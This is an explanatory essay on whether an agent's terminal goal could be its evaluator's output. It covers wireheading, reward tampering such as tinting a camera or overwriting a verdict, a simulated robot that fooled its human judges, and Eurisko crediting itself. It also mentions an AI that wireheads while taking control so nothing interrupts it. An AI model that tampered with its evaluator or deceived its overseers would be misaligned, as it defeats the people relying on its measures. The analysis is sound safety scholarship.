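# Goal, Reward and Perception in Agent Design: Can the Evaluator's Output Be the Terminal Goal?

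## What goal, evaluator, reward and perception each refer to

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. An agent that pursues a goal usually has an evaluator, inside or outside the agent, that judges whether, or how far, the agent has met the goal. For example, a robot that stacks boxes needs a process that returns "stacked" or "not stacked" to determine when to stop. The evaluator's output, which may be a plain "true" or a score, is the verdict. The verdict is normally "stacked" when the boxes are stacked, but it can be wrong. A camera can miss a fallen box, and a capable enough robot could alter the evaluator to return "stacked" while the boxes are still on the floor.

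On the ordinary view, an agent that stacks boxes wants stacked boxes and uses the evaluator to check on them. A rival proposal holds that the agent ultimately wants the evaluator's verdict and stacks boxes only to get it. The dispute is hard to follow when "goal" can mean the boxes, the picture of the boxes, the verdict or any reward that comes after it, so it helps to name each separately.

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. The state, s, is how the world actually is at a given moment, whether or not the agent can detect it. The agent receives an observation, o, such as a camera image. From its observations so far, it forms a belief, which is its estimate of s. Russell and Norvig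 give the example of an automated taxi that is stuck behind a large truck and can only guess at the cause of the hold-up because it cannot see past the truck. The agent then chooses an action, a, which changes the state, and the cycle starts again.

In everyday use, the word "perception" doesn't distinguish observation from belief. When someone looks at a straight stick half under water, their observation is of a bent stick, but they believe it is straight.

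People often confuse the utility function, u, with the reward, r. A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. A reward is the number an agent receives at each step in reinforcement learning, where designers train an agent on such numbers or build it to maximize them. A utility function can rank futures that nobody will ever observe, whereas a reward has to reach the agent at some time and through some channel.

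A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it leads to something else it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, separates the two with a small calculation. Someone's sister has pneumonia. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3. The utility function gives 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and it has no entry for penicillin at all. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability given that action, added up over the outcomes:

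EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s)

This comes to 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it. The drug's value comes entirely from its effect on the probabilities. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would no longer want to give it, even though u had not changed.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental goal causally for agents that maximize reward. Such an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn increases the reward it observes. This definition treats reward as the end that instrumental goals serve. That is fair for the agents the paper studies, but for agents in general it assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether reward can be the terminal goal.

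Wireheading means raising the verdict or the reward by acting on the measuring process instead of doing what designers built that process to measure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly chosen measure. Russell and Norvig imagine a cleaning robot whose designers score it by the amount of dirt it cleans up. The robot cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back out and cleans it up again. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the dirt count stays accurate.

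### The blue-minimizing robot

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011), a LessWrong post, describes a robot that seems to have an obvious goal. The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the matching part of the scene and moves on. An onlooker would say it exists to destroy blue objects, and might guess that a hospital built it to kill cancer cells marked with blue dye, or that a security agency built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

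Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a gray projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time the camera detects the hologram, the robot fires its laser through it, to no effect. A machine with the goal of reducing the amount of blue would have destroyed the projector. Next, someone fits a lens that inverts colors, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence doesn't change the robot's behavior, because the module doesn't control the laser. The module could understand how a hologram works and be appalled at the shooting of yellow objects, and the code would still run as before.

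Alexander argues that the robot has no goal. He calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer" and attributes the goal to the people who wrote the program. One could revise the description to say that the robot minimizes whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except holograms, but he rejects this as fitting a curve to the data after the fact.

In Russell and Norvig's terms, the machine is a simple reflex agent, which means its rules go directly from the current observation to an action. A reflex taxi brakes when it detects brake lights. A goal-based taxi can work out that the car ahead will slow down and that only braking will avoid a collision. When it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, while the reflex taxi would need new rules.

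Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, reach a similar conclusion with a test that an experimenter could run. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to affect the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because, if its heater were replaced with a device that cools, it would go on switching the device as before. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known of the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. The same is true of the robot. If its laser painted things blue instead of burning them, the robot would keep firing, but its engineers would have redesigned it. Both accounts deny that the robot alone qualifies as an agent, but Alexander leaves the goal with the department that ordered the robot, whereas Kenton and colleagues find an agent in the robot and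 its makers taken together.

Adding a planner gives the robot a goal but leaves unclear what that goal is. In the comments under the post, Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves the same way but models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change color, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot fires because of what it expects firing to do. Dai asked what it "actually wants", given that the real world is not such a grid, and other commenters disagreed about the answer. One said that it wants less blue in its own grid, in which case tampering with the camera would work as well as firing the laser. Another thought it wants the world, as its current model describes it, to contain fewer blue cells.

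From here on, the example robot has two additions, a planner and an evaluator. The planner lists possible actions, predicts where each one leads and picks the one with the best score. The evaluator is a program that takes in the camera image and returns true if the laser is hitting a blue thing and false otherwise. The task is now to hit blue things, which is slightly simpler than reducing the amount of blue in the world because each shot either succeeds or fails. Unlike the knowledge in Alexander's side module, this robot's knowledge of holograms, lenses and its own software affects its choices.

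### Four candidates for the goal

When the robot makes a good shot, its laser hits a blue thing, which is a fact about the world state. The camera then records an image of the hit, which is an observation. The evaluator returns true, which is the verdict. Finally, the robot's reward channel receives a 1, which is the reward. The robot could be pursuing any of these four things. Normally they all happen together, so nobody could tell which one it is pursuing by watching it.

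Each link can fail separately. A hologram breaks the first link because the camera shows a blue thing under the laser where there is only air. Glare might lead the evaluator to misread a good image, and a loose wire might stop the reward from arriving. Russell and Norvig give a good reason to treat the step from image to verdict as a separate link. A chess program may observe that it has checkmated its opponent, but judging checkmate to be good requires a standard that the observation doesn't contain.

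Russell and Norvig tell designers to grade an agent by the first candidate, the states the environment goes through. If the grade depended on the agent's opinion of its own performance, an agent could be perfectly rational just by deluding itself that it had done well. This is sound advice about grading, but it does not settle what the agent's own machinery aims at, which may differ from what its designers grade.

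In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) distinguish the reward that is issued from the reward the agent receives. A principal, meaning whoever sets the task, looks at the state and issues an "inner reward" ř = u(s). In their chess example, a referee issues 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. The agent only receives r = d(ř), where the function d represents whatever has happened to the signal on the way. If nothing has altered the signal, d returns ř unchanged. If the agent has rigged its reward sensor, d returns 1 regardless of what the referee decided.

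The inner reward is a verdict, so d captures the gap between verdict and reward. But Everitt and Hutter give their referee direct access to s, so it cannot mistake a hologram for a target. The robot's evaluator has access only to o, so its verdict can be wrong before it sends any signal. The model therefore needs an extra link from o to the verdict if the camera image and the verdict are to count as separate candidates.

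### Where the evaluator sits

The definition of an evaluator doesn't specify its location, so it could be part of the planner, a separate module inside the robot, a device outside it, or a person. Robotics now has working examples of all of these, under the name "success detection".

*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that plans a robot's steps and also judges whether each step has worked. That judgment determines whether the robot tries again or moves on. For a task such as putting a blue pen into a black pen holder, the model combines several camera views, since any one of them may hide the pen. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that its successor, which works from continuous video, finds the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. The successor is less accurate at judging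 progress. It scores 57.4% when sorting video frames into five bands of progress toward completion, where random guessing among equally common bands would score 20%.

The architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 puts the evaluator in its own module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "cost module" inside the agent that computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part of the module is hard-wired and covers immediate problems such as damage. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the first part's future output.

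*RADAR* (2026), a system that collects training data for robots, is closer to the blue-shooting robot. It first rewrites a command such as "put the yellow ball on the blue plate" as a question, because standard vision-language models (which take both images and text) often struggle to evaluate a command directly. A vision-language model then answers the question from the final camera image, and a language model reduces the answer to True or False. The system uses only that value to decide whether to go on to reset the scene or to abort and plan again.

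The success detector in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) can return "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Under its instructions, an object is "in" a container only if it touches the container and no longer touches the gripper. These are conditions on the world, but the detector has to apply them to camera images and whatever information about the scene the researchers supply.

An evaluator can be an outside device, such as RoboJev, a freely downloadable model that takes ten frames of a robot's attempt at a task as input and outputs a probability of success. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested it on 268 new recordings of a type of robot familiar from its training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2%. It did worse on unfamiliar laboratories and robots, where it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89.0%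 of the time, compared with 99.3% on the familiar type. The model Chen started from did slightly better in the unfamiliar settings, at 90.0%. An evaluator's measured error rate therefore applies only to the conditions of the test.

Human evaluators also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects using feedback from human judges. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera and the feedback channel worked as intended, but the judges misread the image. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues to the scene.

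Russell and Norvig advise designers to think of the performance standard as outside the agent altogether, because the agent must not modify it to suit its own behavior. This separation offers limited protection, since the grasping robot misled its judges without any access to their minds.

Location also matters for reward. If the evaluator issues the reward, sending a 1 whenever it returns true, then the reward equals the verdict and the last two candidates are the same. If a person issues the reward, it can differ from the verdict, because the person may have inspected the target directly or may not have been watching. A robot that uses a success check only to choose between retrying and moving on has an evaluator and a verdict but no reward.

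### Four actions and three rankings

Suppose the planner is comparing four actions. The first, which its engineers intended, is to shoot at something blue in view of the camera. The second is to tint the lens blue and fire anywhere. The third is to overwrite the evaluator's output so that it always reads true. The fourth is to shoot a large blue tank that the robot knows is behind it, within the laser's reach but out of the camera's view.

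The table gives the robot's forecast of each action's chance of success under three readings of "success". The numbers are illustrative.

| Action | World: the laser hits a blue thing | Camera: the image shows a hit | Verdict: the evaluator returns true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot a blue thing in view | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Tint the lens blue and fire anywhere | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Overwrite the verdict | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
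| Shoot a known blue target out of view | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, the evaluator returns true for 97% of the images that show a hit and for no others, as long as nobody interferes with it. The first row's value is therefore 0.80 × 0.97, or about 0.78. With a blue lens everything looks blue, so the image shows a hit wherever the beam lands, though only one random shot in ten strikes something that really is blue. Overwriting the verdict involves no shooting. The tank is big and stands still, so it is easier to hit than anything in view, but the camera doesn't record the hit, so the evaluator receives no image of it.

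If success has utility 1 and failure 0, each number is also an expected utility, and each column ranks the actions for a robot with that goal. A robot whose goal is to hit blue things shoots the tank, one whose goal is to get images of hits tints the lens, and one whose goal is a favorable verdict overwrites the verdict. The action the engineers intended doesn't rank first in any column. The view that the verdict is the real goal implies that the third column is the one that matters, and agent designs differ in which column their planners use.

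Reward has no column because its numbers depend on who gives it. If the evaluator gives the reward, the numbers match the verdict column. If a person gives it while watching the camera feed, the numbers match the camera column, provided the person does not notice the tint. Suppose instead that the person walks over to the targets and judges correctly 95% of the time, whether or not there was a hit. The chance of reward is then 0.77 for shooting in view, 0.14 for the tinted lens, 0.05 for the overwritten verdict and about 0.91 for the tank. In that case, a robot whose only goal is reward would choose the same action as a robot whose only goal is to hit blue things.

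The second and third actions are both wireheading. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. When the evaluator issues the reward, overwriting the verdict is the first kind and tinting the lens is the second. Protecting against one does not prevent the other. If the engineers lock the evaluator's code, the robot whose goal is the verdict tints the lens instead, at a penalty of only 0.03. If they seal the lens as well, it shoots at blue things in view, as they had hoped, and so does the robot whose goal is images of hits. The robot whose goal is to hit blue things still shoots the tank, and although it hits its target more often than the other two, the evaluator's log gives it a success rate of zero.

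## The argument that the evaluator's output is the terminal goal

In February 2015, Adam Zerner posted a link on the discussion site LessWrong to the second part of the blog Wait But Why's essay about artificial intelligence. The essay includes a story about an AI that writes cards and keeps writing them after it becomes far more intelligent than its builders. In the comments under Zerner's post, *[LINK] Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2* (2015), the user pinyaka asked why such a clever machine would keep its original goal.

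Pinyaka's own answer was that the machine never really had the goal of better handwriting. Designers can't make that a goal just by naming it. They have to add something that marks samples as good or bad, and pinyaka thought the machine would pursue the good mark. Pinyaka argued likewise that for Alexander's blue-shooting robot, shooting a blue thing is a means to perceiving that the laser is shooting one, and the perception is a means to a return value of "true". On this view, the world state and the observation are both means to the evaluator's output. Pinyaka also appealed to human reward centers, but the argument about machines doesn't depend on them.

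The argument is scattered over many comments. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. An intelligent agent whose behavior isn't fixed in advance needs a process that compares the state it is aiming for with the actual state.
2. The agent's choices respond to the output of that process, which is the verdict.
3. If an agent seeks one thing only because it produces another, the first thing is an instrumental goal.
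4. The agent seeks the target state only because it produces a positive verdict.

Therefore, the target state is an instrumental goal and the verdict is the terminal goal.

Pinyaka added the corollary that an agent able to edit its own goals may find it easier to change what counts as success than to change the world. Pinyaka compared this to becoming a monk and giving up hard goals for trivially easy ones.

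Premises 3 and 4 are enough to show that the target state is instrumental, but not that the verdict is terminal, because the agent might want the verdict for the sake of something else. Premises 1 and 2 are offered only as reasons to believe premise 4, not as steps in the deduction, so most of the argument depends on whether they support it.

### The comparison and the choice

Premise 1 resembles some well-known accounts of goals. *7.8 Difference-Engines*, a section of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, describes a machine that contains a description of a "desired" situation. Differences between that description and the actual situation activate parts of the machine, and each part acts to shrink the difference that activated it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a mind that holds one image of the world as it is and another of the world as the mind wants it to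 be. The mind picks actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second.

But an agent can choose intelligently without checking whether it has succeeded. The penicillin calculation in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* scores two actions and picks the better one, with no step to check whether the sister lived.

Premise 1 is therefore false as stated, though a similar claim is true. An agent that plans needs some way to score the outcomes it might bring about. If it acts over many steps, it usually also needs to check its results to decide when to retry or stop, as the robots with success detectors do. These are different tasks, even if the same program does both.

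When another commenter, Gram_Stone, suggested that they each write out their idea of an AI as rough code, pinyaka offered a short loop. As long as the world state differs from the desired state, the program reads the world state, makes a plan and carries it out. The comparison between the two states determines when the loop ends, but it doesn't determine what the planning step looks for. Pinyaka's argument treats ending the loop and guiding the plan as one job. If the planning step looks for ways to make the world match the desired state, the robot shoots at blue things. If it looks for ways to end the loop, the robot can also corrupt its reading of the world or overwrite the desired state with a copy of the current one. Pinyaka and the other commenters disagreed about which kind of planner an intelligent machine would have, and the loop doesn't specify either kind, because its planning step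 is just a line reading "make_plan".

Premise 2 can mean that the agent uses an evaluation to choose what to do, or that the agent wants a certain evaluation to occur in the future. A hiker who follows a compass north to a hut uses the needle to choose every turn, but wants to reach the hut. If the hiker instead wanted the needle to point at the trail ahead, they could hold a magnet next to it and walk in any direction.

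In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky compares this confusion to a "type error", which a programming language reports when a program supplies one kind of data where another is needed. Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to actions, but they are easy to confuse because both are numbers. The robot fires because firing has the highest expected utility. It doesn't follow that its utility function gives a high number to the outcome "firing had a high expected utility".

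Yudkowsky also argues that the robot has to represent a hit to choose an action that leads to one. This representation is a state of the robot, but it represents a laser striking a blue thing. The robot would aim at the representation itself only if its utility function gave a high number to a different outcome, "I represent the laser as striking a blue thing".

Pinyaka moves from a claim about what causes an AI's behavior to a claim about what the AI aims at. Pinyaka writes that some part of an AI must evaluate whether it is meeting its goals, and that this part "actually determines how the AI will act". In the next sentence, pinyaka contends that a positive response from this part is what the AI is "actually going for". Elsewhere pinyaka starts from the assumptions that something motivates an AI and that this something is a component of the AI. "Motivates" can also refer to either the cause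 of behavior or its aim, and a component can cause everything a machine does without being what the machine is trying to affect.

### Means and ends

Premise 3 is the usual definition of an instrumental goal. One way to apply it is to remove the consequence and see whether the agent still wants the thing. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone pockets their car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and they take the keys back out of their pocket.

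Hits on blue things normally lead to positive verdicts, and the robot may know this, but that doesn't show that it shoots in order to get positive verdicts. Hits also produce smoke, and nobody would conclude that the robot shoots in order to make smoke.

Yudkowsky describes how value passes from ends to means in a well-ordered goal system. An event inherits value from the effects the agent expects it to cause. In his worked example, taking an action is worth 14.81 more than not taking it, so an event with an 83% chance of leading to that action inherits 83% of the difference, or 12.29.

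The same arithmetic works for the robot. Suppose its designers assign a value of 10 to hitting a blue thing and nothing to the verdict. The verdict inherits none of that value, because it comes after the hit and doesn't cause it. Now suppose they assign 10 to the verdict and nothing to the hit. The evaluator returns true for 97% of images that show a hit, so a hit in view of the camera inherits a value of 9.7. The two robots have the same camera and evaluator, and hits lead to verdicts equally often in both, but Premise 4 is true only of the robot whose designers assigned the 10 to the verdict.

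The other robot may still use accurate verdicts to decide whether to fire again. In that case the verdict is a means to more hits, which is the reverse of pinyaka's conclusion.

The blue tank behind the robot separates hits from verdicts, just as the earthquake separated the keys from the chocolate. Only a robot that values hits has a reason to turn around and shoot the tank. Premise 4 is therefore a testable claim about how a particular agent works.

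The claim that the evaluator's output is the terminal goal is plainly false of an agent that has no representation of its evaluator. Yudkowsky mentions Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue couldn't search every line of play to a win or a loss, so it rated positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features, and used these ratings to guide its moves. But it could consider only chess moves and positions, so it couldn't represent the program that did the rating, or a position as a means of getting a high number from that program.

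Deep Blue did choose positions because they got high ratings, and if its ratings had been wrong, it would have headed for bad positions that scored well. This shows that the ratings caused its choices, which is premise 2 in its harmless sense. But premise 4 requires that the agent seek the position for the sake of the rating.

*The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) shows why moving the goal inside the machine explains little. Observers of a robot that collects stamps decide that it must really be maximizing a stamp counter in its own memory. They must then explain how it chooses actions that raise the counter. They would say that it builds a model of the world from its sensors, predicts what each action would do, and takes the one with the best result. That explanation works just as well with stamps in place of the counter, so there was no need to treat the counter as the goal.

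### The regress

The verdict is terminal only if the chain of means and ends stops there, and premise 1 makes it hard to see why it would. "The evaluator has returned true" is itself a fact about the world, since it means that some piece of hardware is in a certain state. To pursue that fact intelligently, the robot needs, by premise 1, a process that compares the desired output with the actual one. This process is a second evaluator with its own verdict. By the reasoning behind premise 4, the robot seeks the first verdict only because it produces the second. Pursuing the second verdict would require a third evaluator, and so on without end.

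In 2001, fourteen years before the exchange, Yudkowsky made this objection to the view that any indicator of success becomes a system's real goal. He imagines a mind that counts the goals it has achieved, decides that its true purpose is to raise the count, and consumes whole solar systems to store larger and larger numbers. He asks where this reasoning would end, since by the same logic the mind should go on to decide that its true purpose is to believe that it is storing larger and larger numbers.

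If the regress never ends, no verdict is terminal and the conclusion is false. If it ends at the first verdict, there should be a reason it ends there and not one step earlier, at the hit.

Pinyaka's argument is supposed to cover any evaluator, including a separate device or a person, so the reason can't just be that the verdict is inside the agent and the hit is outside it. Even when the evaluator is a program in the robot's memory, the planner has no privileged connection to it. The planner has to predict how its actions will affect that memory, just as it does for a target across the room, and it can be wrong about either.

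A better reason is that a verdict is itself a check, so it doesn't need another one. A program that receives "true" can simply halt. This is right for a program that only reacts to verdicts, but a robot that plans to obtain them has to predict whether each action will lead to one and then score the predictions. If it can score a predicted verdict without a second evaluator to confirm the verdict afterwards, it can also score a predicted hit without the first evaluator to confirm the hit. The robot that shoots the tank does so even though it will never receive confirmation.

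Pinyaka also noticed the regress and took it as support for the argument. Pinyaka wrote that to make an AI care about keeping its target the same over time, designers would need "yet another evaluation function", and the AI would then care only about that function's output. The regress doesn't support the argument, because the argument would apply again to the new function's output.

The regress objection removes the reason to think the chain must end at the verdict, but it doesn't show that the chain can't end there. If designers assign a utility of 1 to the evaluator returning true and 0 to everything else, the robot's terminal goal is the verdict. The robot won't go on to prefer believing that the evaluator has returned true, for the same reason that a robot built to value hits needn't go on to prefer verdicts.

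### The reply from definition

An anonymous commenter in the thread thought the question rested on a misunderstanding. The commenter argued that in machines that have goals, each goal is stated explicitly in some formal language. A goal is instrumental if its definition makes causal reference to another goal, and terminal otherwise. Making a terminal goal is then "trivially easy", since a programmer only has to write one whose definition doesn't refer to another. The user FeepingCreature had made a similar point, arguing that if an AI could discover its terminal goal wasn't terminal, that would only mean its designers had failed to give it the terminal goal they intended.

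Pinyaka replied that defining a terminal goal doesn't show that anyone can build an intelligent system that has one. Giving a machine a terminal goal is easy if its behavior can be written down in full. Otherwise, designers have to connect the behavior to something that evaluates the results, and pinyaka thought this connection was the kind of causal link that the definition forbids. Perhaps someone could avoid the problem by writing trillions of lines of code, but as far as pinyaka knew, nobody had done it or proved it possible.

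The point about building is fair, and one of pinyaka's opponents largely conceded it. Asked how an AI could value states of the universe themselves, the user Houshalter called this "the quadrillion dollar question" and admitted having no idea how to solve it. Houshalter could offer only a toy example of an AI that keeps a model of the universe, uses its sensors only to update the model, and counts the paperclips in that model. This AI would have no reason to fool its sensors, because its model would predict that doing so leads to no real paperclips. The example shows that such a goal is coherent, but it leaves open how to build one into a system that has to learn what a paperclip is.

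The point about causal links is mistaken. The rules of chess define checkmate without mentioning any computer. A chess program needs code that detects checkmate to play properly, but that code only applies the definition. Similarly, "the laser hits a blue thing" doesn't mention a camera or an evaluator, even if the robot needs both to do its job.

The anonymous commenter's example of a terminal goal, shooting a laser at the coordinates of blue objects "detected in my field of view", is less convincing than the definition. The word "detected" makes the goal depend on the camera. A machine with this goal has no reason to turn around and shoot the tank, and it might count a shot through a hologram as a success. The goal is terminal by the commenter's test because it refers to no other goal, yet it is partly about observations, so a terminal goal doesn't have to be entirely about the world.

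The test also works only if there is a written goal to inspect. The commenter doubted that humans have any terminal goals, because human goals may form a network in which each one depends on others. A machine that learned its behavior from examples might not contain an explicit list of goals either. Finding out what such a machine is pursuing requires studying its behavior or its internal workings in cases where hits and verdicts do not match.

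### Whether it is easier to edit the goal

To test pinyaka's corollary, suppose the robot can rewrite its evaluator's criterion from "the laser is hitting a blue thing" to "the laser is on". After that, it gets a positive verdict whenever it fires, which takes less effort than looking for blue things.

But the robot has to decide whether to make the edit while it still has its old goal. If that goal is to hit blue things, the edit produces no hits and leaves the evaluator unable to detect misses. The edit serves the robot's goal well if that goal is the verdict. An easier method only appeals to an agent that counts it as a way of succeeding, so the corollary holds for agents whose terminal goal is already the verdict, but it gives no reason to think that other agents have that goal.

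Yudkowsky describes an AI that foresees a future in which its goal system has broken down and it is enjoying enormous amounts of pleasure. The AI thinks "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!" because it judges that future by its current goals. It regards its goal system as a tool for achieving those goals, so it sees a short circuit in that system as a defect.

Yudkowsky argues that this isn't circular by separating the content of a goal from its representation in memory. It makes sense for an agent to protect the memory that stores a goal, because doing so helps to achieve the goal. It would be circular, however, to value hamburgers because one would otherwise end up with fewer of them. He compares protecting the memory to refusing a lobotomy because one values one's intelligence, which isn't circular even though the frontal lobes help to make the decision.

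An agent has this protection only if it understands what its goal system is for and can predict what an edit would do. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI too limited to foresee the results should leave its goal system alone.

He also quotes a real case from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the early 1980s, Lenat's program Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one's worth, up to about 1,000. One of the first rules quickly reached 999. Lenat's team found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and could have got around ordinary safeguards, so the team moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

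Eurisko shows that a program with access to its own evaluator can end up corrupting it, as pinyaka expected, but it doesn't show that the program did so through reasoning. The rule had no goal. It happened to assign itself credit, and the scoring system rewarded rules that had credit. A system can therefore drift toward higher scores even if no part of it has that as a goal.

Even if an agent does want positive verdicts, as pinyaka describes, rewriting the criterion for them wouldn't change its terminal goal, because it would still want them. FeepingCreature observed that a reward-maximizing AI that changed its terminal goal would be like one that learned to seek the absence of reward. The agent pinyaka describes would have every reason to resist an engineer who tried to make it indifferent to verdicts.

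It wouldn't necessarily be harmless either. The user JoshuaZ pointed out that an AI might wirehead and also try to control everything around it so that nothing could interrupt it. Pinyaka later answered that an AI might want only as much reward as it can process, or might care about the present and make no plans for the future. These are all possible utility functions, and we can't tell which one an agent has just from knowing that it values its evaluator's verdict.

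After Gram_Stone referred pinyaka to *Creating Friendly AI*, pinyaka replied, "Okay, I am convinced", citing its account of how a goal system evaluates goals and subgoals. Gram_Stone then corrected part of their own argument. They had thought pinyaka meant that an AI would invent a reward signal for no reason and start maximizing it. They now understood pinyaka to mean an AI that deliberately deludes itself by rearranging the matter that stores its model of the world, which it uses to work out what its actions are worth. Gram_Stone accepted that this could happen, but not in an AI with a well-ordered goal system.

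### Three readings of the claim

"The verdict is the terminal goal" could be a truism, a description of one kind of agent, or a claim about all intelligent agents. The commenters switched between these meanings without saying so.

Read as a truism, the claim means that an agent that chooses by scoring its options follows its own scores. In some comments, pinyaka claims little more than this, for example that what an agent values is always its value system's output of "this is valuable". The truism holds for any agent that chooses by scoring, which includes any robot with a planner but not Alexander's original robot. The robot that shoots the tank and the robot that overwrites its evaluator are both following their scores. The truism therefore can't be used to predict which of the two an engineer will get, and it doesn't imply the corollary about editing goals.

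As a description of one design, the claim applies to agents that predict their evaluator's output and rank actions by that prediction. Such an agent must have a world model that includes the evaluator and a utility function that depends on the evaluator's output, and it must value the target state only as a way to get that output. Engineers could build such a robot, and they could identify one by reading its code or by offering it the tank. FeepingCreature and Houshalter both rejected pinyaka's general claim, but they agreed that an AI built only to maximize a reward signal would pursue the signal.

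There are also designs in between. Suppose the robot gets 10 units of utility for hitting a blue thing and 1 for a positive verdict. With the chances of success given earlier, shooting the tank is worth 9.5, shooting a blue thing in view is worth about 8.8, tinting the lens is worth about 2 and overwriting the verdict is worth 1. The verdict is one of this robot's terminal goals, but the robot still shoots the tank. Showing that the verdict is a terminal goal therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

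If the claim covers all intelligent agents, every one of them would have to represent its evaluator, value the evaluator's output for its own sake, and value nothing else in that way. A single intelligent agent with a different terminal goal would refute it. Houshalter's paperclip counter is a counterexample in theory, though pinyaka could reply that it isn't intelligent.

Pinyaka did say something like this about machines that become much more intelligent. A machine might start out wanting paperclips and lose that goal along the way. Nornagest, another commenter, saw some merit in this, because thought experiments about unstoppable paperclip makers assume that someone has solved the problem of keeping an AI's values stable. Without a solution, Nornagest wrote, the goals of self-modifying agents tend to collapse into a loose equivalent of wireheading. FeepingCreature thought that any AI would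 have to overcome this problem before it could become superintelligent, because an AI that wireheaded early on would stop improving.

Specialists also disagreed about this. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed the literature in 2013. He concluded that wireheading was still an unsolved problem in self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to do it. Calling the problem unsolved means only that nobody knows how to rule wireheading out, which is a much weaker claim than that it always happens. In an essay on wireheading, Brian Tomasik suggested that it may not be very common, but he had no confident answer. He noted that evolution weeds out organisms that fake their own reward signals, so the rarity of wireheading among animals may be weak evidence about newly built machines.

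These are claims about what tends to happen to agents as they learn or modify themselves, and the four premises don't bear on them. Pinyaka's most specific suggestion of this kind was that training might leave a machine with the more direct goal of getting a good output from the evaluator, because the reward depends on the target state only through the evaluator. That could be true of some trained systems and not others, even if premise 4 is false of agents in general. Finding out which takes experiments on those systems.

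## The same argument about human desire

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure, including relief from pain. On this view, people want things like meals and friends only for the pleasure they will bring. A common argument for this view resembles pinyaka's argument that a machine's terminal goal is its evaluator's verdict. The argument is that people feel pleased when they get what they want, so pleasure must be what they wanted. Pleasure corresponds to the verdict, and the meal to the hit on a blue thing. Philosophers have debated this inference for centuries, and some of their objections apply to machines better than others.

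### Butler's stone

In *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour*, one of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), Joseph Butler distinguishes self-love from particular appetites. Self-love is the general desire for one's own happiness, which is internal, while particular appetites are desires for external things, such as food, revenge or a neighbor's good. Butler argues that getting a thing is pleasant only if one already has an appetite for it, so eating without an appetite for food would be no more enjoyable than swallowing a stone.

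If Butler is right, nobody could live by self-love alone, because happiness consists in satisfying other desires, and a person without them would have nothing to enjoy. On his account, we also can't infer that someone wanted a thing for the pleasure just because she was pleased to get it, since she would be pleased too if she had wanted the thing itself.

Some hedonists call every desire selfish because both the desire and the pleasure of gratifying it belong to the person who has them. Butler replies that in this sense nobody could ever act from anything but self-love. We would then need new words to distinguish a person who coolly calculates their own advantage from one who accepts certain ruin for revenge. Calling every desire selfish in this way is a truism, much like saying that an agent follows its own scores.

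A more careful hedonist has two replies. First, food may be more pleasant than stones because of how human tongues and stomachs work, even without a prior desire for it. People enjoy the smell of a garden they walk past, for example, without having wanted to smell it. Second, the hedonist can agree that people want food and still maintain that they want it for the pleasure, because Butler's argument doesn't address why they want it.

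The robot illustrates the first reply. Its evaluator returns true for hits because its designers gave it that criterion. Something has to favor hits before a hit can lead to a positive verdict, but the evaluator's code can do this even if the planner values only verdicts. Butler's argument therefore removes one reason for thinking that every robot's terminal goal is the verdict, but it doesn't rule out a robot with that goal.

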